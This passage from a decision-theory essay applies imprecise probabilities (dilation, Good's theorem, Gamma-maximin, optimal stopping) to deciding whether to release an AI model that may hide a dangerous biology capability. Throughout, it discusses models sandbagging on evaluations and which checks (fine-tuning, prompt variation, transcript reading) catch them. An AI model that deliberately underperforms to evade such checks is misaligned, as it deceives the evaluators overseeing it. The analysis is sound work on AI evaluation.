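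A harder objection comes from Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which is roughly that people who know what they will rationally believe tomorrow should already believe it today. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that White's puzzle and this principle together make Joyce's account inconsistent, so its defenders must either reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's puzzle. The evaluator faces the same difficulty. They know today that tomorrow's interval will run from 0 to 0.06 whatever the score is, so it seems they should replace 0.03 with that interval now.

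A defender can answer that the two possible intervals for tomorrow only look alike, because the distribution that would give D a probability of 0.06 after a low score would give it 0 after a normal one. Each distribution's expected probability for D tomorrow is exactly 0.03, so each one satisfies Reflection. The evaluator knows where the ends of tomorrow's interval will be but not which distribution will be at which end. This is a good answer if an opinion is the whole set of distributions, but it fails if an opinion about D is just the interval, and an evaluation report would probably contain only the interval.

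Anyone who uses ranges will face some dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report a theorem that if any event has an imprecise probability and independent coins are available, tossing a fair coin will dilate something. For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.47, and X is the event that it lands heads or the model has D. If p is between 0.01 and 0.10, the probability of X is between about 0.475 and 0.523. Before a fair coin is tossed, the proposition that it lands heads if and only if X is true has a probability of exactly 1/2. After the toss, the proposition's probability is an interval that extends to both sides of 1/2. Wasserman found consequences like these unacceptable. Seidenfeld did not see them as a reason to reject indeterminate probabilities, and together they advised statisticians not to worry yet but also not to dismiss dilation as unimportant. The dilation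 in this example is harmless because no evaluator cares about the proposition, but the low score is a problem because it dilates D.

### Can the whole set spread out?

Dilation is about a single event. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen ask whether a test can move the members of a set further apart overall. They define the distance between two members as the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. The diameter of the set is the largest distance between any two members. A test distends the set if every possible result increases the diameter.

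The low-score test dilates D without distending the set. Before the test, all members agree about the probability of D and of a low score, but they disagree about how the score and D are related. For example, the member with a = 0 gives a probability of 0.53 to the event that the model either scores low and lacks D or scores normally and has it. The member with a = 0.06 gives this event 0.47, a difference of 0.06. After either result, the largest disagreement is still 0.06, but it is now about D, the event that matters, instead of one nobody had asked about. This fits Goutis's view that the uncertainty existed before the test.

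Two distributions can also move further apart whichever way a test comes out, without any event dilating. Stewart and Nielsen describe two distributions over four outcomes that are 0.10 apart. One test result increases the distance to about 0.17 and the other to about 0.11, yet no test on those outcomes dilates any event. An evaluator who tracked a single capability could miss this spreading, which would matter to a review board that has to agree on a whole list of capabilities. Stewart and Nielsen note that a devious experimenter could design a test that moves a group further from consensus however it turns out. They also advise caution about general lessons, because the answer depends on how distance is measured. Both results bring the same two distributions closer together under Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure.

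Bayesians often respond to worries about disagreement by arguing that shared evidence will reduce it in the long run. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who learn from the same evidence. If the first gives zero probability to every event that the second does, the first is certain that their forecasts will converge as the evidence grows. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld later extended the result to closed convex sets of probability distributions with finitely many corners, provided that all members agree about which events have probability zero.

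These theorems offer an evaluator little reassurance. They don't limit how long convergence takes, and a team that stops after five rounds is far from the long run. The theorem for sets also doesn't apply if members differ on which events have zero probability. This happens if d could be zero, because some members then give a find zero probability and others don't. *Divisive conditioning* (1997), by Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, shows that in certain models dilation persists as the data grow without limit.

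A more basic obstacle for the low score is that the theorems guarantee agreement about future observations, and the members already assign the same probabilities to those. If the team tested a thousand similar models, every member would predict about half of them to score low, so no pattern of scores could favour one member over another. The members would still give different probabilities for D after a low score, unless somebody found out which of the models had D.

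### What would show which way a low score points?

What the evaluator lacks is the probability that a model with D would score low. Call it h. By Bayes' rule,

P(D after a low score) = 0.03h / 0.5 = 0.06h,

and P(D after a normal score) = 0.06(1 − h).

A low score is reassuring if h is below 0.5 and alarming if h is above it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that there is no dilation if the direction of dependence is certain, so the evaluator can rule it out just by establishing whether h is above or below 0.5.

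| What the evaluator knows | After a low score | After a normal score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about h | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.06 |
| h is at most 0.5 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| h is at least 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.03 |
| h is between 0.10 and 0.28 | 0.006 to 0.017 | 0.043 to 0.054 |

The last row comes from splitting h into two parts. Suppose a dangerous model that is trying its best scores low 10% of the time, and one that is sandbagging always scores low. If k is the probability that a dangerous model sandbags on this test, then h = 0.1 + 0.9k. A low score is reassuring if k is below about 0.44. If the evaluator can show that k is at most 0.2, h lies between 0.10 and 0.28, and the two results fall on opposite sides of 0.04. The test would then settle the choice between release and restriction, which it previously made harder.

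The score can't provide this evidence, because all the members of the set predict it equally well. A team could measure the 10% figure by giving the same questions to models that are known to have the ability and have no reason to hide it, including password-locked models with the password supplied. The value of k is harder to measure, because studying a model that researchers trained to sandbag doesn't show how often other models sandbag.

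One source of evidence is models whose dangerous ability was found in another round. If most of them had scored normally on the biology questions, that would suggest a low h. The sample would be biased, though, because models that were caught may be worse at hiding than those that weren't.

The team could also put the same questions to the model where it has no apparent reason to underperform, such as in an ordinary customer's request for help with coursework. A large rise in the score would point to sandbagging. But recent models often identify prompts as possible tests, so an unchanged score would be little evidence against it. Reading transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance is an even weaker check, and it failed in Taylor and colleagues' blind contest.

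Following up on the low-scoring model directly is more promising. The team could fine-tune it on correct solutions, which worked on every sandbagger in that contest. If the ability appears, the question is settled. If it doesn't, and this extra round has a fairly high power of 0.5 against models that scored low on purpose, the upper limit on p falls from 0.06 to about 0.031, which is only back to roughly where it was before anyone saw the low score. No study has established a power of 0.5 for sandbaggers that researchers didn't plant.

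Fine-tuning has another advantage, which follows from a result of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's about likelihoods. They consider sets that fix the probability of an event but leave open how that probability is divided among the ways the event could be true. Here, those ways would be the kinds of dangerous model. If a test has at least one outcome that every kind of dangerous model is more likely to produce than any kind of harmless model, the test can't dilate D, because that outcome raises every member's probability of D. Revealing the capability is such an outcome, as long as the test has some chance of exposing each kind of dangerous model. Neither a low score nor a normal score on the biology questions is such an outcome, because dangerous models that hide their ability tend to score low and those that don't tend to score normally.

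The team should decide whether a low score counts as evidence for or against D before anyone sees the score. Otherwise a developer could switch between members of the set and cite a probability of zero for D whatever the score, explaining a low score as inability and a normal score as a sign that the model has nothing to hide.

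## Can it be rational to refuse a free test?

If an evaluator expects the interval to widen whatever the score is, they might prefer not to ask the biology questions. A theorem rules out this preference for someone with a single probability. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of such a person's decision, and raises it whenever some result could change their choice.

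### Why free evidence normally helps

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) lays out the proof as a table, and the same layout works for the biology questions. Under one member of the credal set, dangerous models are certain to score low, and low and normal scores are equally likely. For this member, p is 0.03 before the test, 0.06 after a low score and 0 after a normal one.

| | Low score | Normal score | Average |
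|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better option in each column | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Without the test, this member has to choose one option for both columns, and the lower average is 30. With the free test, they can restrict after a low score and release after a normal one, which lowers the average by 10, to 20.

The general proof is just as short. Write f(j, k) for the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that result. The theorem is that

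Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of choosing after learning the result, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. In each column, the best option for that column is at least as good as the option that is best overall, so summing over the columns makes the left side at least as large as the right. With losses, minima replace maxima and the inequality reverses.

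Good's theorem is about the average over possible results, so a particular result can still raise the expected loss. For the member above, the expected loss rises from 30 before the test to 40 after a low score.

The theorem also assumes that the person maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. The evidence must be free in a strict sense: neither getting it nor knowing it changes the available options or how good their outcomes are. Bradley and Steele give the example of someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. Hearing who did it costs no money, but it isn't free in this sense because it spoils the book.

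*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions. The choice between options must not affect which state of the world is true, and the person must choose consistently over time. Elicitation may violate the first condition, because fine-tuning a model on a correct demonstration could teach it the ability the evaluator was looking for.

People must also be able to tell what their evidence is. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, a viewer can only narrow the direction down to the true one and its two neighbours. The viewer is offered two bets, one that the number is even and one that it is odd. Each bet wins 0.40 or loses 0.60. Before looking, the viewer should decline both.

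If the hand points at 1, a glance leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. The viewer loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so looking guarantees a loss of 0.60. The viewer has a precise probability throughout and updates on the directions the glance leaves open, so evidence can be harmful even when probabilities are precise. A viewer who knew exactly what a glance could reveal in each case would work out the true direction, but this viewer can't tell which three possibilities the glance has left.

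### Paying to avoid the biology questions

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the whole credal set. Release has an expected loss of 30 before the test, but after either score, p ranges from 0 to 0.06, so the expected loss ranges from 0 to 60. Gamma-maximin judges release by its worst case, 60, which is higher than the 40 for restriction, so it requires restriction.

An evaluator who follows this rule and reasons backwards can see that taking the test will lead to restriction and a loss of 40, while skipping it will lead to release and a loss of 30. The evaluator would therefore accept an added loss of up to 10 to avoid a free test.

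This evaluator would restrict the model after either possible score, low or normal, but would release it without learning the score. This happens because Gamma-maximin uses a different worst case each time. After a low score, the worst case is that dangerous models always score low, and after a normal score, it is that they never do. These can't both be true, and under every member of the set, releasing the model whatever it scores has an expected loss of 30.

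In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so with a probability of 1/2 for black it is worth 1. If the person first learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Gamma-maximin then recommends declining the bet, so the person would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it was. If they had known that one urn held eight black marbles and the other held two, learning which urn was selected would have raised the value of their position from 1 to 1.1.

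Bradley and Steele's findings about how the main decision rules behave agree with those of Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who published a similar sequential problem in 2008.

Using such evidence can lead to large losses. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), someone who knows the probability of an event sees a signal with an unknown connection to it, then guesses whether the event will happen. After the signal, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rule that minimises the worst case is to guess by tossing a coin. If the event's probability was 3%, a person who followed this rule would be wrong half the time, while a person who ignored the signal and guessed that the event wouldn't happen would be wrong 3% of the time.

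Good's theorem supports taking the test under each probability function in the credal set, but only if the same function also guides the later decision. In the biology example, the expected loss with the test is 20 under the function on which dangerous models always score low, and also under the function on which they never do. The first figure assumes restricting the model after a low score and releasing it after a normal one, while the second assumes the opposite. Bradley and Steele point out that no single function in the set determines the later decision. If the decision maker will use Gamma-maximin and restrict after either score, skipping the test has a lower expected loss under every function in the set.

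### Permitted but never required

E-admissibility and maximality permit both release and restriction after either score, so an evaluator who uses one of these criteria and thinks ahead can't predict which they will choose. Bradley and Steele handle this by giving each member of the credal set a list of expected losses, one for each way the later choices might go. This is the list for the member under which dangerous models always score low.

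| After a low score | After a normal score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Release | 20 |
| Release | Release | 30 |
| Restrict | Restrict | 40 |
| Release | Restrict | 50 |

Skipping the test leads to release and a loss of 30. In this version of maximality, skipping rules out testing only if, for every member of the credal set, the loss from skipping is lower than every loss on that member's list. Testing is permitted here because it might lead to a loss of 20. Skipping is also permitted, because testing might lead to a loss of 50.

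Bradley and Steele prove that this version of maximality always permits taking free evidence. Whatever the result, the criterion permits the option that is then best under any given distribution in the set. That distribution's list therefore includes the case in which the person always chooses the option that is best under it, and by Good's theorem, that case is at least as good as not learning. So skipping the evidence can't have a lower loss than everything on the list. E-admissibility also always permits taking free evidence. Both criteria sometimes permit paying to avoid free evidence but never require it, whereas Gamma-maximin sometimes does.

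However, the criterion lets an evaluator in the biology example pay almost 20 to skip the test, twice the limit under Gamma-maximin. An evaluator who paid 15 and then released the model would have an expected loss of 45, whereas taking the free test and restricting the model whatever it scored would have an expected loss of only 40. In the marble example, a person may pay up to 1.5 to avoid learning the urn, although the bet they are protecting is worth only 1. The criterion allows this because the person can't count on later making the choice with the lower expected loss.

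Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. A rule that ranks every pair of options, as Gamma-maximin does, has to violate the independence assumption and can therefore require paying to avoid free evidence. Maximality instead leaves some pairs unranked. They conclude that "never pay to avoid free evidence" is too strict for people with imprecise beliefs, and that a reasonable standard is that paying should never be the *only* permitted option. This standard rules out the theory's worst result, a requirement to pay to avoid evidence, but it doesn't tell an evaluator whether to run the test.

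They also observe that the problem cases for rules like maximality apparently all involve dilation. In the biology example, however, preventing dilation of D doesn't quite solve the problem. If the evaluator knows that dangerous models score low at most half the time, the test no longer dilates D, and Gamma-maximin recommends releasing after a low score and restricting after a normal one. Before the test, this plan has an expected loss between 20 and 35. Skipping the test still has a loss of 30, so Gamma-maximin would recommend accepting an added loss of up to 5 to skip it, and maximality would permit this.

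The aversion disappears with better information. Suppose a dangerous model scores low between 10% and 28% of the time, as in the last case considered earlier for this test. Releasing after a low score and restricting after a normal one then has an expected loss between 23 and 28.4. The test reduces expected loss by at least 1.6 under every member of the credal set, so under all three criteria the evaluator must take it if it is free.

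*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves more generally that, for the class of credal sets in its title, a more informative experiment is always at least as valuable as a less informative one, even for someone who reapplies Gamma-maximin after each result. The credal set in the original biology example can't belong to that class, because the test makes such a person worse off.

### Choosing the whole plan first

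So far, the evaluator has predicted their later decision. They could instead choose a complete plan before seeing the score and then carry it out. The four possible plans compare as follows, where a is the probability of D after a low score and could be anything from 0 to 0.06.

| Plan | Expected loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Release whatever the score | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict whatever the score | 40 | 40 |
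| Release after a low score, restrict after a normal one | 20 + 500a | 20 to 50 |
| Restrict after a low score, release after a normal one | 50 − 500a | 20 to 50 |

Under Gamma-maximin, the evaluator releases the model whatever it scores. The loss is 30, the same as for skipping the test, so the evaluator has no reason to pay to skip it. The other two criteria also rule out paying, because under every member of the set, testing and then releasing regardless has a lower loss than paying any amount to skip the test and then releasing.

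*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves the general version for Gamma-maximin. The value of free information is at least zero as long as the plans that ignore it are available, but can be negative if the person must act on it. In the biology example, a rule requiring the evaluator to respond differently to the two scores would leave only the last two plans. Their worst expected loss is 50, so the test would be worth −20.

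*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains the gap between choosing a plan and choosing step by step as a difference between two opponents. The first picks a distribution from the set before the score is known. Against this opponent, releasing the model whatever it scores has an expected loss of 30. The second picks after seeing the score. After a low score, it can choose a distribution in which dangerous models always score low, and after a normal score, one in which they never do. Release then has an expected loss of 60 whatever the score, so the evaluator should restrict the model.

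The earlier opponent is the better model of the biology test, because the way dangerous models tend to score doesn't change when the result arrives. Since no opponent can change it then, the evaluator would give up 10 unnecessarily by guarding against one who could.

Ye generalises the case for planning. His principle is that people should prefer a more informative free experiment to a less informative one if they are certain to follow the plan that looked best at the outset, because more information makes more plans available and never removes any. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Someone who consults the better forecast can take an umbrella with probability 7/8 when it predicts rain and 1/8 when it doesn't. They will then carry an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, as if they had followed the worse forecast. They can also follow the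 better forecast and carry an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, which no plan based on the worse forecast can achieve.

Having more plans to choose from can't hurt, as long as adding an option never makes a previously excluded option permissible. Most decision rules meet this condition, but rules that minimise regret can violate it, as in the earlier limited-release example.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person would keep to the plan. After a low score, Gamma-maximin favours restriction, so an evaluator who keeps to the plan acts against their current assessment. Elga made the same objection in the case of Sally. According to Ye, most writers on the value of evidence side with Elga and think people should predict their later choices and work backwards from them. Defenders of planning reply that it is inconsistent to approve of a plan and then abandon it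 when the expected situation arises. Ye leaves the dispute open, because his principle covers only people who are certain they will keep to their plans.

In the biology example, the defenders of planning seem to have the better case, since the later preference for restriction relies on worst cases that contradict each other. But their plan is to release the model whatever it scores, which makes the test useless, so the evaluator should decline it if it costs even 1. The same is true for an evaluator with a single probability who would release the model regardless.

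### Would you trust your better-informed self?

Another account of the value of evidence doesn't depend on a theory of sequential choice. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proposes that people value evidence if they treat their better-informed selves as experts. He defines this trust in terms of bets. A bet is desirable to a person if it has positive expected value under every distribution in that person's credal set. The person trusts an expert if, supposing that the expert finds a bet desirable, the person finds it desirable too.

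Molinari proves that people with imprecise probabilities always trust their updated selves in this sense, even when the evidence causes dilation. The proof requires every distribution to give every possibility a positive probability, so it excludes the two most extreme members in the biology example. This trust is weaker than the Reflection Principle as critics of dilation apply it, because it doesn't require today's interval for D to match tomorrow's.

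He also restates the result using a sealed box. The box contains the alternative if the informed self definitely prefers it to the default option, and otherwise contains the default. People who trust their informed selves prefer the box to the default if there is any chance that the box contains the alternative.

Suppose release is the default in the biology example. Release might have an expected loss anywhere from 0 to 60, so the informed evaluator never definitely prefers restriction. The box therefore always contains release, so its expected loss is 30. If the evaluator knows instead that dangerous models score low between 10% and 28% of the time, the informed evaluator definitely prefers restriction after a normal score, and the box has an expected loss between 23 and 28.4.

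This shows that the harm comes from the informed evaluator changing course when the evidence is unclear, as happens here when Gamma-maximin leads them to switch from release to restriction, and not from changing course when the evidence clearly supports it. Molinari's result covers only choices between two options, and it doesn't show that a person will use the evidence well. Someone can trust their informed self's definite preferences and still have good reason to worry about what that self will do when it has no definite preference.

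The philosopher Das has also tried to defend the value of evidence. He attributes the problem to what he calls unreflective inquiry, in which people revise their beliefs by a rule that violates a weak version of the Reflection Principle. If they judge each choice separately, gathering free evidence can then be irrational. Das proposes a norm that governs a person's choices over time. Ye describes it as a special decision rule for people with imprecise credences, and notes that Das claims the value of free evidence only for those who follow it. Das and Ye therefore agree that judging each decision in isolation causes the problem, and both ask for some discipline across time.

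### Could a laboratory use this to skip a test?

In the running example, a developer can never justify skipping a free round of elicitation by arguing that it would only create confusion and push the developer into needless restrictions. A round either shows that the model has D, in which case everyone agrees on restriction, or finds nothing, which never raises any member's estimate of p.

If p is below 0.04 under every member of the credal set, the evaluator would release the model either without the round or after a null result, so the round's only effect is to catch some dangerous models. With p at 0.03 and d between 0.01 and 0.5, a free round reduces expected loss by between about 0.3 and 14.4. If p is above 0.04 under some member, an evaluator using Gamma-maximin would restrict the model without the round, at a loss of 40. After the round, the evaluator would release the model only if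 the expected loss was at most 40 under every member, so the round can't make things worse.

The argument therefore applies only to indirect tests, such as the biology questions, whose results people can interpret either way. Even then, the developer needs a more precise estimate of p than the published evidence supports. If p ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, as in the original example, Gamma-maximin requires restriction before the test and after either score, so the developer gains nothing by refusing the test.

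The argument also assumes that testing ends with the score. Suppose the team can follow the questions with a round that adds 1 to the loss and has a power of 0.5 against any dangerous model, whatever its score. After either score, running that round and releasing the model after a null result has a worst expected loss of 32.2, which is better than restricting it. Before the team asks the questions, the expected loss of the whole sequence is 16.6, the same as without them. The questions do no harm because running the extra round is a better response to an ambiguous score than restricting the model. But a developer may not have a round this powerful against models that sandbag without being trained to.

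A developer's own rules can also create a reason to avoid tests, as the default "restrict unless release is required" does in the biology example. Before the test, release is required, because 30 is less than 40 and everyone agrees on p. After either score, release is permitted but not required, so the default imposes restriction. A developer that wants to release its model therefore has a reason to skip the test. A regulator who adopts this default should also decide which tests are compulsory, and find out what a low score means before attaching consequences to it.

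Good's theorem also concerns a single decision-maker, while a test result may reach regulators, customers and competitors. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off. A developer may well expect to lose from a low score, for instance because a regulator might demand safeguards or a customer might go elsewhere, so the test isn't free to the developer. But much of that loss comes from other people making better-informed decisions, which is a poor reason to let the developer withhold the result from them. A result that could help an attacker is a more serious concern, but the developer can address it by restricting who sees the result.

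Skipping the test also makes it harder to resolve the ambiguity that supposedly justified skipping it. If the biology questions take little effort to run, a developer can ask them, record the answers and release the model as planned. If someone later discovers that the model had the capability all along, its score will help the next evaluator interpret their own model's score.

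## When do the criteria permit or require stopping?

In most comparisons so far, the team could run at most one more round. Suppose instead that the team can run any number of rounds, each costing 1, and that p again starts anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. After every null result, the evaluator can release, restrict or continue. Each member of the credal set has one value of p and one value of d, and d stays the same in every round.

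A testing plan then needs only one number, N. The team runs up to N rounds, restricts the model if a round finds the capability, and releases it otherwise. (A plan that ends in restriction whatever the rounds show is always worse than restricting immediately.) Write q for (1 − d)ᴺ, the chance that a dangerous model gets through all N rounds. The expected loss is

(1 − p)N + p[(1 − q)/d + 40(1 − q) + 1,000q].

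Testing takes all N rounds if the model is harmless and (1 − q)/d rounds on average if it is dangerous. A dangerous model also adds a loss of 40 if the danger is detected in any round and 1,000 if it is not.

An option is permitted at a decision point if a permitted plan from that point begins with it. For E-admissibility, the evaluator can find such plans by working backwards. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, point out that if the later part of a plan isn't E-admissible at the point where it starts, the evaluator can discard every plan that contains it.

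The table gives the results for three states of knowledge about d. E-admissibility and maximality agree throughout, so they share the first four rows.

| | d = 0.5 | d from 0.05 to 0.5 | d from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release permitted | From the 3rd null result | At once | At once |
| Release required | From the 6th null result | From the 33rd | Never |
| Another round permitted | Until the 6th null result | Until the 33rd | Until the 38th |
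| Restriction permitted | Never | Until the 14th null result | Always |
| Gamma-maximin | Test until the 6th null result, then release | Restrict at once | Restrict at once |
| Gamma-maximin, if only a find allows restriction | Test until the 6th null result, then release | Test until the 33rd, then release | Release at once |

### When everyone agrees on d

Release is the best option under a member of the credal set if it is no worse than restriction, which requires p to be at most 0.04, and no worse than another round, which requires pd to be at most 1/960. As in the single-probability example, looking one round ahead is enough to check the second condition.

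With d at 0.5, the second condition means that p must be at most 1/480, or about 0.0021. The lowest p in the credal set is 0.0025 after two null results and 0.0013 after three, so the evaluator must continue until the third null result. From the third to the fifth, they may either release or continue. The highest p is 0.0035 after five null results and 0.0017 after six, so every member of the set meets the condition after the sixth, and release is then required.

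Restriction is never permitted when the team can plan for up to six rounds, although Gamma-maximin required it when only one round was left. The worst expected loss was 53 with one round and is 11.1 with up to six, compared with 40 for restriction. The longer plan has a lower loss because it gives the team more chances to detect a dangerous capability, although the model is no safer.

### When the test might be weak

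Now let d range from 0.05 to 0.5. Under the member with p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, a round saves an expected 0.48 but costs 1. Releasing the model untested is the best option under this member, so both criteria permit it.

The point at which release is required moves in the opposite direction. Release becomes optimal last under the member of the credal set with a prior of p = 0.10 and d = 0.05. After 32 null results, the expected saving from another round under this member is still 1.01, slightly more than the round costs. After 33, it falls to 0.96, which is less than the cost, so release is optimal under every member.

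Restriction also remains the best option longest under this member. At the outset, the best testing plan under this member has 33 rounds and an expected loss of 53, so restricting, with a loss of 40, is better. After 13 null results, continuing to test still has an expected loss of 40.3. After 14, a plan of 19 further rounds has an expected loss of 39.3 under this member and less than 40 under every other member, so both criteria exclude restriction.

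If d may be zero, both restriction and release stay permitted no matter how many null results accumulate. Null results never change the estimate of a member with d = 0, so restriction at 40 is always better than release at 100 if p = 0.10, and release at 10 is always better if p = 0.01.

Testing does eventually stop. After many null results, the model is very likely harmless under members with a high d, while under members with a very low d the next round is unlikely to find anything. Testing still has some value under members in between, with d near 0.03, but after 38 null results the expected saving from another round is only 0.98 even under these. Every member now favors stopping, but some favor releasing the model and others restricting it, and no permitted test can settle the matter.

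Doubt about the test has these two opposite effects because release is permitted if at least one member of the credal set favours it, but required only if all of them do. Widening the range of d adds members, so it can only make release easier to permit and harder to require. A low d makes future rounds look like a waste of money, which is a reason to stop now. It also makes past rounds uninformative, so a high p stays high. A low d therefore favours release when p is low and restriction when p is high.

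A weak test makes it easier for the criteria to permit release at the outset, so that permission gives little reassurance. A requirement to release is more informative because it must hold even under the most pessimistic probability distribution in the credal set.

### Gamma-maximin over many rounds

When d is 0.5, the member that started at p = 0.10 is again the worst case, both before testing and after every null result. Gamma-maximin therefore requires testing until the sixth null result and then releasing.

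When d might be as low as 0.05, the worst case combines p = 0.10 with d = 0.05. Every testing plan has an expected loss of at least 53 in that case, so Gamma-maximin requires restriction before any testing. An evaluator who used the midpoints of both ranges, p = 0.055 and d = 0.275, would run up to nine rounds and expect a loss of about 13.8.

That result is sensitive to the lowest defensible value of d. If it were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the best plan would have up to 26 rounds and a worst expected loss of 39.5, and Gamma-maximin would require testing. The switch comes at a minimum d of about 0.078. The result also depends on how much testing has already happened. If a regulator made the team run 14 rounds and all came back null, Gamma-maximin would then recommend up to 19 more, followed by release. Two evaluators with the same rule and the same initial opinions could therefore reach different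 decisions. One could restrict while the other releases, because the second had to run tests that the rule recommended against.

When d may be zero, every round of testing is useless in the worst case. Restriction still has a loss of 40, so the rule again requires restriction.

Some developers might prefer to restrict a model only after someone has demonstrated the dangerous capability. Under this policy, until a round finds the capability, the evaluator can only release the model or continue testing. If d may be zero, the worst expected loss is 100 for immediate release and 100 + N for a plan with N rounds. Gamma-maximin therefore requires immediate release, without any testing, of a model that it would have restricted if the policy allowed it.

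A small positive minimum for d changes the answer completely. With the same policy, lowering that minimum to reflect more doubt about the test first raises the maximum number of rounds before release, then reduces it to zero. The maximum is 6 rounds if d is at least 0.5, 33 if it is at least 0.05, and 38 if it is at least 0.03, but it falls to 27 at a minimum of 0.015 and to none at 0.01.

An evaluator could also take the opposite attitude and aim for the best expected result across the set. Arharas, Bouhadou and colleagues (2023) study stopping problems of this kind in *Optimal Stopping under Model Uncertainty in a General Setting*. The best case is p = 0.01 and d = 0.5 in all three columns of the table, so this evaluator would run up to three rounds and then release in every column, and doubt about the test would never affect the decision.

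### Working backwards from the last round

The calculations above compared whole plans, which becomes impractical when there are many. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) adopts step-by-step choice partly because people with limited resources can't search every complete strategy. The usual shortcut is to work backwards from the end, and *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) shows when this is valid for someone who uses Gamma-maximin.

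Let Xₜ be the payoff from stopping at time t, and let T be the last possible time. The value of the problem at the end is U_T = X_T. At every earlier time it is

Uₜ = max{Xₜ, min E_P(Uₜ₊₁)}, with the minimum taken over all P in the set, given what is known at time t.

The decision-maker compares the value of stopping now with the lowest expected value of continuing under any distribution in the set, and stops the first time that stopping is worth at least as much (Uₜ = Xₜ). If the set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary method for optimal stopping.

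In the running example, the evaluator has losses instead of payoffs. Write pₙ for the highest probability of D in the set after n null results, and r for the probability that the next round finds the capability. The recursion becomes

V(n) = min{1,000pₙ, 40, 1 + max[40r + (1 − r)V(n + 1)]},

with the inner maximum taken over the values of r in the set at that point. Suppose d is 0.5. After six null results, release has a worst expected loss of 1.7. One step earlier, release would cost 3.5 and another round 2.8, so the evaluator tests. Continuing backwards gives 3.9, 5.2, 6.6, 8.5 and finally 11.1 at the outset, which is what the comparison of whole plans gave.

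### Why the shortcut can fail

Working backwards doesn't always give the best plan, as an example from Riedel shows. A game has two steps, each up or down. A player who stops after one step gets 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. A player who waits for both steps gets 6 if one was up and the other down, and nothing otherwise. The steps are independent, and the player considers two possibilities, that the chance of going up is 1/3 in both steps or that it is 2/3 in both.

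Suppose the player can also take 2.5 at the start and walk away. The player works backwards from the later choices. After an up step, waiting earns something only if the next step is down. The lowest chance of that is 1/3, so waiting is worth 2 and the player would stop and take 3. After a down step, waiting earns something only if the next step is up. It is again worth 2, so the player would wait rather than stop and take 1. At the start, the worst case is that an up step has a chance of 1/3, which makes continuing worth 7/3, or about 2.33. The player therefore takes the 2.5.

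But a player who waits for both steps gets 6 with probability 4/9, whichever possibility is true, so the expected payoff of waiting is 8/3, or about 2.67. The player who worked backwards therefore stopped too early.

The error comes from using two worst cases that can't both be true. After an up step, the player worried that the chance of going up was 2/3, and after a down step, that it was 1/3. Each worry is reasonable on its own, but the chance is the same after either step.

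Riedel's recursion is valid if, for any two distributions P and Q in the set and any stopping time, the set also contains the distribution that follows P up to that time and Q afterwards. Riedel calls this condition time-consistency, and others call it rectangularity or stability under pasting. A set that meets it has one distribution that is the worst case at every stage, so a person using the set behaves as if they had only that distribution. Which distribution is the worst case depends on the decision they face.

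Riedel proved exactly which sets qualify when each step has two possible results. At each step, the chance of one result must be free to take any value between two limits, whatever values it took at earlier steps. The limits can depend on the results so far.

### A fixed but unknown d

An evaluator who repeats the same test doesn't have a set like that. If d is unknown but fixed, a strong first round means a strong second round.

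Suppose that p is 0.10 and d is either 0.05 or 0.5. Pasting the two members together can produce a distribution in which the first round finds the capability with probability 0.05, as if d were 0.5. After a null result, the second round finds it with probability of only about 0.005, as if d had been 0.05 all along. A single value of d could produce both numbers only if d were about 0.91 and p were about 0.055. Nobody on the committee believes anything like this, so the set fails Riedel's condition.

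Uncertainty about p alone is enough to make the credal set non-rectangular. Even if everyone agrees that d is 0.5, pasting the member with p = 0.01 to the one with p = 0.10 yields a distribution in which the first round's power is about 0.09 rather than 0.5.

In the running example, this does no harm. The worst case is the highest p with the lowest d both before and after each null result, so the worst cases at different stages don't conflict. The recursion leads to the same decisions as comparing whole plans, both when d is 0.5 and when it ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. Riedel shows a similar result for a driver who is looking for a parking space near a destination and doesn't know what share of the spaces are free. A lower share is worse for the driver at every point along the road, so the driver should act as if the lowest plausible share were correct. If that share is one in a hundred, the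 driver should start looking 68 spaces from the destination.

Riedel also assumes that all members agree about which events are possible, so his theory does not cover the case in which d may be zero.

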